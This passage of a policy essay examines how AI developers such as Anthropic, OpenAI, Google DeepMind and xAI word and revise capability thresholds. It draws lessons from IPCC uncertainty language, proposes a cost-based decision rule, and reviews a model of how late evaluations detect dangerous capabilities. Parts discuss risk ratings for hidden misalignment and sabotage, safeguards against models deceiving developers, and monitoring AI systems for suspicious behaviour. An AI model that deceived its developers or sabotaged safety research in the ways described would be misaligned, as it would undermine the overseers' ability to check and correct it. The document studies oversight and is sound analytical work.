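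The record on temperature doesn't show the same bias. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections made since the 1970s. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. Some errors have been overstatements. Of 114 simulations that the IPCC examined in 2013, 111 showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than was observed. The IPCC's 2007 report also made a badly mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

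The climate scientists Judith Curry and Peter Webster argue that pressure to reach a consensus makes the IPCC too confident. This is compatible with Brysse's argument, because a group can settle on a range that is both too low and too narrow.

The sea-level case suggests a risk that authors will leave out whatever they cannot quantify, but I would not assume from it that every consensus report understates danger. The same omission could occur in a report on AI-accelerated research, because benchmark scores are much easier to include than the effect of automation on future discoveries. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes, in words if they have no numbers, which would have helped with the ice sheets.

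### International panels on climate and AI

The IPCC's authority comes partly from its slow procedure. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie et al., 2026) puts the length of a cycle at five to seven years. In the sixth, which ran from 2015 to 2023, more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers produced about 8,000 pages. The seventh will end in 2029 or 2030. At the end of a cycle, authors and government delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line until every government accepts it. Delegates can press for different wording, but the summary must stay consistent with the scientists' full report.

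Governments don't usually question the agreed text afterwards, at least in the UN climate negotiations. Anthropic had no text with that kind of acceptance when it hoped to persuade governments and competitors that a threshold was near. But agreeing on such a text the same way would be far too slow for AI, because time horizons will grow tenfold in a year if they keep doubling every 3.6 months.

AI could speed up part of the work. Buck and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can complete systematic literature reviews in hours instead of months. But they point out that much of the IPCC's value lies in the discussions through which scientists and governments reach a shared view, and faster reading doesn't shorten those discussions. They also worry that people who get the findings through chatbots will miss the carefully chosen language about uncertainty.

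The International AI Safety Report is a much faster attempt at the same kind of synthesis. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and governments nominate an advisory panel. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates between them. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any contributor. Governments don't approve the text line by line, which saves years, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. The report discusses the strength of the evidence and the gaps in it, but it appears to have no fixed scale for either probability or confidence, unlike the IPCC.

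In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their main task is to write an annual summary of the research, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The founding resolution does not require a scale of confidence, so the members would have to choose one themselves.

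Neither body is well placed to announce that a company has crossed a threshold, because both mainly assess published research and the best evidence about a frontier model is usually inside the company that built it. But they could fairly quickly agree on a set of terms and numbers for companies and outside evaluators to use in their reports. A government could then compare a statement from Anthropic with one from OpenAI without guessing what each meant by "unlikely".

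### The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses many likelihood terms similar to the IPCC's. It describes one kind of hidden misalignment in Anthropic's models as "very unlikely" in its main claim, and as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in four supporting claims. Whether the supporting claims justify the main one depends on the probabilities behind them and how much the claims overlap.

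Suppose someone starts with even odds that the problem exists. Each of two arguments would reduce the chance to 20% on its own, and each of two others would reduce it to 35%. If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce the chance to about 2%, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. If they all rest on the same evidence, the chance falls only to about 20%, which is "unlikely".

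The overall ratings are also hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that these levels have strict definitions and notes that Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the change came from more dangerous models and how much from a reassessment of earlier ones.

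#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The wording mattered most in the part on automated research, because the threshold there is a doubling. According to Brinsa's comparison of the two versions, Anthropic said in the public one that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

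METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators, using figures in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

METR could, without contradiction, rate the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models as low and still think it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Its main concern is a much larger acceleration, in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A company can therefore be close to the early-warning threshold while still far from that larger acceleration.

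The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess. But it was an unqualified statement of fact, which the IPCC reserves for overwhelming evidence, and Anthropic was privately much less certain.

#### A calibrated version

Anthropic thought its estimate of a doubling was more likely too high than too low. The chance that the true factor was at least 2 was therefore under 50%.

How far under depends on the width of the uncertainty. Anthropic published no interval in its August statement, but METR's later estimate of 1.9 had an interval that extended up to 2.8. If the uncertainty in July was about as wide in proportion, the chances are as follows:

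| Median estimate of the acceleration | Chance that it was 2 or more |
|---|---|
| 1.97 | 47% |
| 1.9 | 40% |
| 1.8 | 30% |

On the IPCC's scale, the first two are "about as likely as not" and the third is "unlikely". A small disagreement about the median would change which term applies, so the number is more informative here.

Anthropic had several kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores and the opinions of its staff, but most of it came from inside the company. METR later found that reasonable changes to the analysis of the scores moved the answer from 1.1 to 2.9. I would call this medium evidence with low to medium agreement, so confidence in the probability is low.

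Under a strict reading of the IPCC's rules, Anthropic should then have given no probability at all, only a range and a level of confidence. That rule suits a body that can wait for better evidence before its next report. It suits a threshold less well, because the question has a yes-or-no answer and readers who get no probability will supply their own. It seems better to give the number and make clear how weak its basis is. Anthropic could have written:

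In mid-July 2026, our best estimate was that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of slightly less than 2. We put the chance that the true factor was 2 or more at about 40% (range 30–50%). We have low confidence in this probability because it depends heavily on how we analyze our benchmark scores, and one good new measurement could change it substantially.

The first sentence gives the estimate, the second gives the probability, and the last two give the confidence. "Overall progress" replaces "research" because readers could otherwise think the factor describes individual researchers' productivity, which can double long before the company's progress does.

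A fuller version would also separate the size of the acceleration from its cause, as the IPCC's rules require, and this could have changed the answer. thezvi reports that Anthropic did not believe AI had caused the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos. If there was a 40% chance that total progress had doubled, and an 80% chance that, if so, AI's share was large enough to count, the chance of both was 32%.

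#### What confidentiality prevents

METR could state its main conclusions freely in its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Much of the evidence METR had found most informative had several plausible interpretations, so both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained uncertain even with access to it.

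These redactions make a full traceable account impossible. METR published the next best thing, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gives readers an idea of what is missing. But nothing in the calibrated version above would help a competitor train a model, so Anthropic could have published it in August. Readers didn't learn that a crossing was plausible until November, nearly four months after the date the report covered, which is about how long time horizons have recently taken to double.

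A company that would prefer not to announce a crossing can still publish a probability of 40% when the evidence supports 55%, and no one can prove the number wrong from a single forecast. An evaluator with access to the same evidence can make this harder by recording its own probability before seeing the company's, then publishing both. METR would also have to change its wording, because it called a crossing "plausible", which appears on neither of the IPCC's scales and could mean 15% or 60%.

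## Changing the threshold as models approach it

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Several changed what counts as crossing a threshold while the company's models were approaching it. Readers have to judge whether such a change corrected a mistake or let the company avoid a commitment.

### How to tell a correction from an escape

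A company corrects a threshold when it replaces a definition that identifies the wrong models. For example, if it learns that a written exam is a poor measure of real danger, it is right to stop relying on the exam. A company can also raise a threshold to keep a model below it and avoid the safeguards it promised, and this change can look the same in writing as a correction. A company can also declare a crossing on weaker evidence than it had said it would need. It may do this out of caution or to advertise a powerful model, but either way readers are left unsure what the next declaration will mean.

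Outsiders can usually find out when a company changed a threshold, whether it still reports results under the old definition, and who approved the new one, even though they cannot see its motives for the change.

A company that chooses a threshold's definition after seeing its model's results can pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Suppose three definitions are equally defensible and a model has a 50% chance of crossing each. If the company commits to one in advance, the chance of a crossing is 50%. If it chooses afterward, it can avoid a crossing unless the model meets all three, which has a 12.5% chance if the outcomes are independent. Real definitions overlap, so the advantage is smaller, but METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's acceleration differed widely enough to give a company plenty of choice.

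Reporting results under both definitions removes most of this advantage, because readers can see whether the change altered the answer. This works even when a company has a good reason to change the definition late.

It matters who approves a change to a threshold, because the people who would have to delay a launch have a stake in how the threshold is defined. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object, but this rule gives it no veto. Anthropic has also shortened the notice it promises. In the 2024 policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it promised to publish each new version before it took effect. The current policy also allows publication on the same day.

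### Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2023 to 2026

| Effective date | What counted as a crossing | What a crossing required |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 15, 2024 | Ability to significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards |
| March 31, 2025 | Level 4: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
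| | Level 5: dramatically accelerating effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
| February 24, 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursuing the company's own published safety goals |
| April 2, 2026 | The same, specified as aggregate progress | The same |
| July 8, 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling progress relative to two baselines | The same |

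The October 2024 change looks like a correction. Autonomous replication means that a model can obtain money and computing power, copy itself and keep running without human help. In its change log, Anthropic explained that it had used this ability as a trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards, but it kept the ability as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards. By 2025, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models were well short of that when Anthropic made the change, since even five months later the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

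The same rewrite relaxed some rules that Anthropic had just failed to keep. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. It had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin that the old policy required, and the new policy no longer specified a margin. The company's reasons were that the short deadline had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them, and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed its failures voluntarily, but it changed the rules after it knew the results.

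Readers commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disagreed about how much the rewrite had weakened the policy. One objected that employees would now improvise tests, and that a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models would judge the results. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation either.

Splitting the threshold into two levels in March 2025 made it clearer and attached specific safeguards to each level. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, the company put the standard into effect for the first time. Anthropic argued that the threat from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees would be capable of theft.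 That may be right, but people are likely to doubt the company's stated reason because it changed the standard so soon before having to meet it.

#### The removal of Level 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped Level 4 when it took effect on February 24, 2026, two weeks after the company had concluded, with difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously used the one remaining threshold to define Level 5. The company also stopped promising an affirmative case, although it recommended that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold.

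The timing of the rewrite reflects badly on Anthropic. Under its 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The next such model would have triggered Level 4's requirements, but after the rewrite no model could trigger them.

The practical loss was smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. GovAI adds that the new Risk Reports may include some of what an affirmative case would have contained. Anthropic also still tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. In August, according to thezvi, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on this test, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also stated each time whether it thought the model could do an entry-level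 researcher's job.

#### The two later revisions

In April, Anthropic settled on defining the threshold by aggregate progress instead of researchers' productivity. It wrote on its update page that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's change log it wrote that the revision involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. The choice mattered because the company may already have crossed the threshold based on productivity.

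The July revision added a second baseline, which can make a threshold harder to meet but never easier. It took effect on July 8, one week before the date on which METR later judged a crossing plausible. Anthropic's reason for the revision was sound, as explained earlier, and thezvi also thinks the new wording is fine. But someone who knew only the dates would suspect that the company was raising the threshold to avoid crossing it.

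The best evidence against that suspicion is that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, under the stricter definition. A company determined to avoid a crossing would presumably have revised the definition again. By then, however, a crossing placed a much smaller burden on the company than it would have in 2025. According to GovAI's summary, one of Anthropic's arguments for the February rewrite was that expensive safeguards had given it an incentive not to declare crossings. If that is right, Anthropic may have been able to declare this one partly because it had few consequences.

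Anthropic based its November declaration on an expected doubling, which its policy already allowed, and it said plainly that it was doing so. But the rule allows very weak grounds. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. He also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

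### The May 2026 change to the biological threshold

Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons has changed too. The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or making that work much less technically demanding. Since May 26, 2026, the threshold has depended on whether a model can replace scarce specialists, of whom the world may have only hundreds. It applies only to weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

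Anthropic explains in its change log that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern". There is a case for that, since lack of expertise may well be what stops such teams, and the new text is more specific about who is being helped and how. It also uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold won't rise as people get used to better models.

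But thezvi worries that the new version covers only one route to a weapon. A model that greatly sped up an existing program without replacing its specialists could meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one. The difference matters if one of Anthropic's models meets only the 2025 definition, which the company could check by assessing its current models under both.

### Commitments that weakened without explanation

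Anthropic at least leaves a record of its changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found less of a record at other companies. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may"). One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

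The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for its 2025 policy, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more without devising new practices. SaferAI had helped write the third-place framework, from the Emirati company G42, but the researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score.

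Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some circumstances. In the final August version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and the final version no longer included them.

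Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI research much less precise in version 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company then removed both the number and the years, and it still uses the vague wording that was left. In version 3.0 it also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment.

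Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can simplify its public text while making its internal rules stricter, and that some of the original promises may have been mistakes. They object that without a change log or stated reasons, outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies. They contrast both cases with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped a more important promise but came with a long public explanation. Two companies are too few to show how common unexplained weakening is. The xAI case is still hard to defend, because the company removed the thresholds only after releasing a model that exceeded them.

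### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change what a threshold requires in practice without editing its text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating California's SB 53. The group said that the framework required safeguards at this level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

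OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its indirect tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that the text didn't look ambiguous and that OpenAI could have amended it before the release.

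OpenAI's reading is sensible as policy, since a model that soon gets stuck without human help is less likely to carry out sabotage. But OpenAI's own people approved this reading, and the company published it alongside the model, knowing that the stricter reading would require safeguards it had not applied. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would have required the extra safeguards until OpenAI changed the text, and would give every developer a reason to write clearly.

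Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to make their promises vaguer, because it is difficult to violate a promise that only says what the company "may" do.

### Whether a threshold that can be rewritten binds anyone

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects that if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company will act as though it had crossed. In both cases, the company would act on its judgment at the time, and the threshold would add little.

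Thezvi thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, but he objects that if-then commitments were supposed to work even when judgment failed. People under pressure to launch a product will find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count, and many of those reasons will seem convincing. He therefore argues that a company should sometimes honor a threshold it now thinks is wrong, because "that is what commitments are for". In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complained that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

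Developers defend changing thresholds by pointing to how little anyone knew in 2023. Anthropic chose its first autonomy threshold before it understood the threat, and keeping it would have meant building safeguards around an ability that the company no longer considered dangerous at that level. Specific test methods also went out of date as research advanced. Developers who must meet obsolete requirements have less time to address real dangers.

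GovAI makes a related argument that openly dropping the promise to pause, and explaining why, was the best of Anthropic's three options. Anthropic thought that pausing would put less careful developers in the lead. Keeping the promise but using its escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. In 2023 that clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version of the policy Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold.

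The argument about early guesses is a strong reason to change a definition, but not the safeguards attached to it. In February 2026 Anthropic changed both at once. Its reason for weakening the safeguards was that competitors might not match them, which would have applied even if the definition of Level 4 had been perfect. If a company revised the two separately, it would be much easier to see which argument supported each change.

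Thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes be allowed to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to need much better evidence for doing so than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. One way to do this would be to apply any looser definition only to models whose training starts after its publication. The company could still fix its mistakes, but it could not use a revision to clear a model it was about to release.

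### Disputes over AGI

When nobody is responsible for defining a threshold, people can move it in either direction, as they have with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people once treated Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, as a sign of human-level intelligence. In 2025, judges in one experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but few researchers concluded that AGI had arrived. Others have lowered the bar. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing models already qualify, because general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject.

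Both moves can be defended, and because nobody fixed a definition beforehand, neither side can show that the other has broken a rule. For OpenAI and Microsoft, money depended on the answer, because their contract gave each company different rights once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

### How climate scientists revise their records

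Climate scientists also revise their measurements, sometimes in ways that affect a political dispute. In 2015, scientists at the American agency NOAA corrected the agency's ocean temperature record, partly because buoys, which give slightly cooler readings than ships, had been replacing them as the main source of data. The correction more than doubled the estimated rate of global warming between 1998 and 2012, from 0.039 to 0.086°C per decade. That undermined the claim that warming had paused, and the chairman of a congressional committee demanded the scientists' emails.

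Outsiders could settle the dispute because they had the data. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues built separate records from buoys, satellites and floating sensors, none of which mixed ship and buoy measurements. Their results agreed with NOAA's new version. The NOAA scientists' motives no longer mattered much once other people could repeat the measurement.

Versioned datasets make this kind of check easier. Each temperature record has a version number, so a researcher can state exactly which one an analysis used. Anthropic similarly publishes old versions of its policy, with changes marked in most of the recent ones. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, date and deadline of goals the company has completed or changed. These documents record Anthropic's promises, but to repeat the assessment, an outsider would also need the scores and the method behind each decision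 about a threshold.

A fixed baseline keeps a standard from moving with the thing it measures. Weather services update what counts as "normal" every ten years and currently use the average for 1991–2020. That period was already about 0.9°C warmer than 1850–1900, so using it as the baseline would understate total warming. The World Meteorological Organization therefore keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change.

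Google's "historical rates" have no such protection. Suppose AI progress runs at a steady rate of 1 for five years and then at 2 for two years. The rate has doubled relative to the first five years, but it is only 56% above the seven-year average of 1.29, and would have to reach 2.57 to count as a doubling of that average. The required rate keeps rising as the fast period continues. Restoring the years 2020–2024 to the definition would prevent this.

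Publishing the old and new series side by side shows how much of a change comes from the method. When the IPCC raised its estimate of past warming in 2021, it explained that about 0.1°C of the increase came from better data and methods rather than further warming since its previous report. An AI company could do the same by reporting its acceleration factor under both the old and new baselines.

Sometimes nobody can recalculate the old series, such as when a test has become saturated or the company has retired it. Weather stations face this problem when they replace a thermometer, and the usual advice is to run both instruments together for at least a year. AI models change too fast for a year to be practical, but a company could assess its next two or three models under both definitions before dropping the old one.

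## When uncertain evidence should trigger action, and who should decide

Suppose a developer has a clear definition of a threshold and honestly estimates a 40% chance that its new model has crossed it. Someone still has to decide whether 40% is enough to act on. Waiting for proof risks serious harm, while acting on a suspicion may waste a lot of money, so the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be.

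### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards and the model has not crossed, the safeguards were needless and cost C. If the developer adds none and the model has crossed, the harm costs L more than the safeguards would have. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of waiting is pL. Acting is better when

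pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad, so that L = 19C, it should act when the probability reaches C/(C + 19C), or 5%. Of 20 models that each have a 5% chance of having crossed, one on average will have done so. Protecting all 20 wastes 19C on the models that haven't crossed and prevents a loss of 19C from the one that has, so the developer breaks even. When misses are this much worse, 19 false alarms for one real crossing don't show that the rule is too cautious.

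The rule also shifts the burden of proof to developers that want to go without safeguards. If the rule requires action at a 5% probability, they have to be at least 95% sure that their model has not crossed the capability threshold. Evidence that sounds reassuring often falls short of this. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, the lowest available answer covered everything up to 50%, so the result could not have met the standard even if everyone had chosen it. A developer that estimates a 40% chance of a crossing should act if missing one would be more than 1.5 times as bad as adding needless safeguards.

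The rule is weak because nobody can estimate L well. If L is between 9C and 99C, the developer should act at a probability between 10% and 1%. If L is 10,000 times C, as it might be for a catastrophe that killed millions, the developer should act at 0.01%, and no evaluation could show that the probability was below that. Taken literally, the rule would then require every safeguard for every model.

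It works better if developers apply it to each measure separately, because the costs differ so much. Extra monitoring might be worthwhile at 1%, filters at 5% and a halt to training only at 30%. Making a measure temporary also reduces C. OpenAI paused its largest training run in 2026 when it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The pause cost far less than abandoning the run would have.

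The developer also needs a way to estimate p. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each link states how the probability of one variable depends on another. A new test result then changes the estimates for everything connected to it. The paper uses the example of phishing, where the risk depends on how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how many messages they can send and how good the defenses are. The method shows which assumptions matter, and it also helps estimate L because it covers harm as well as ability. But experts would have to guess many of the probabilities, and those guesses can have the same errors as any other expert survey.

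### Two precautionary activations in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, although it had done so for every earlier model. It judged each model separately, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those safeguards.

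OpenAI did much the same in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer by itself. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met its definition of High, which is that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

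Neither company published a probability or an estimate of the costs, so outsiders can't tell whether they acted on a probability of 5% or 50%. But both accepted that a lack of proof of danger did not justify going without safeguards.

The companies may have been wrong about the models, since the later laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from models of that period. Even if both activations were false alarms, they could still have been the right decisions given what the companies knew at the time. The downside was also fairly small, because the filters mostly affect a narrow range of subjects.

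### Early-warning thresholds and safety margins

Acting when there is only a low probability that the threshold has been crossed doesn't help much if the safeguards take months to build. An early-warning threshold has to leave room for the interval between tests, the time a test takes and the time needed to prepare the safeguards. If these add up to T months and a measure of capability doubles every D months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the safeguards are ready.

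For example, suppose a government considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous. Evaluators test models every three months, each test takes two weeks, and safeguards take another three months, for a total of 6.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon could grow 3.5-fold in that time, so the warning has to come at about 11 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, 21 hours would have been early enough. A fixed margin can therefore become too small if AI research accelerates.

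The margin also has to allow for measurement error. If the measured horizon might be too low by a factor of 2.3, the warning has to come when the measured horizon reaches five hours. But if the measurement was right, the warning comes about 11 months before the danger, and the developer pays for four or five months of safeguards it didn't yet need. Choosing the margin therefore also means trading false alarms against misses. The margin also relies on ability rising fairly smoothly, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt.

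### Why even good tests detect a crossing late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out how far an AI system can pass a threshold before its evaluators notice. Their mathematical model makes three main assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, y, and evaluators can order their tests along it.
- Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which tests there detect an ability that the system really has.
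- Evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. A system always fails tests for levels it has not reached, so there are no false alarms.

If the system's true level is yₜ, the probability that the evaluators report a level of ŷ or lower is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

The chance of missing a crossing of the threshold y* is the probability that every test between y* and the system's current level, yₜ, misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, this chance is e^(−k(yₜ − y*)). At the moment of crossing, yₜ equals y*, so the chance of a miss is 100%. It falls only as the system moves further past the threshold, so some delay is unavoidable. The estimate is also biased downward, by about 1/k on average, because tests in this model can produce false negatives but not false positives.

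Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a system that advances by one unit in each period:

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay, if evaluators detect the crossing | Chance that they never do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 periods | Almost zero |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
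| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 periods | About 40% |

If one unit were one doubling of the time horizon, a delay of 1.5 periods would be more than five months. The average delay can also mislead because it leaves out crossings that nobody detects. That is why it is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the last row's tests are worse.

Where the tests are placed matters as much as how many there are. If the threshold lies well above level 6, where testing has almost stopped, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%. If evaluators instead concentrate on the levels above 6 and neglect the lower ones, they will probably detect the crossing eventually, but it will surprise them. Their average estimate of the system's level, by the formula, is only about 1 when the system reaches the threshold at 5.

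Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests close to the current estimated level, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. Developers whose easier tests have become saturated instead have many tests below the threshold and few above it. More tests won't help if people ignore the results. Bova and colleagues warn that staff may dismiss an early alarm as a false positive, especially close to a deadline, and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

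The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of real evaluations in this way. Assuming no false alarms simplifies the calculation but leaves out half of the problem the decision rule is meant to solve. The tests are also treated as independent. If poor elicitation made them all fail together, real delays would be longer.

We can still use the formula to estimate how much a negative result should reduce concern. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is one unit past the threshold and an 80% chance that it is below. If no test detects a crossing, the probability that the system is past the threshold falls to 13% with a sensitivity of 0.5 and to 3% with a sensitivity of 2. Under the 5% rule, the developer needs safeguards in the first case but not in the second. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore gives them a financial reason to pay for better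 tests.

### Anthropic's declaration of November 10, 2026

Anthropic's research threshold was the first for which a company explicitly acted on a forecast. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its reason, quoted by Zinner, was that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is months old.

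The policy doesn't specify how likely the expected doubling has to be. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward believing they had not. A probability below 50% but well above 5% fits both statements. If L is 19 times C, action is warranted above 5% and Anthropic should have acted in July, but if Anthropic needed a crossing to be more likely than not, it was right to wait.

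Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic deciding, so soon after METR's estimate, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below the threshold for automated research. He tentatively agreed with the company's low rating for misalignment risk. He also agreed that the model had not reached the higher biological threshold, but asked what result would have been high enough. In one test, graders thought teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a trigger stated in advance, readers can't tell how close that result is to requiring action.

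The declaration changed little at first. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It wants its staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs combined.

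These measures address a real danger without requiring Anthropic to slow down. The company warned investors that it "may lose visibility" over parts of its research as AI does more of the work.

### Whether precaution persuades anyone else

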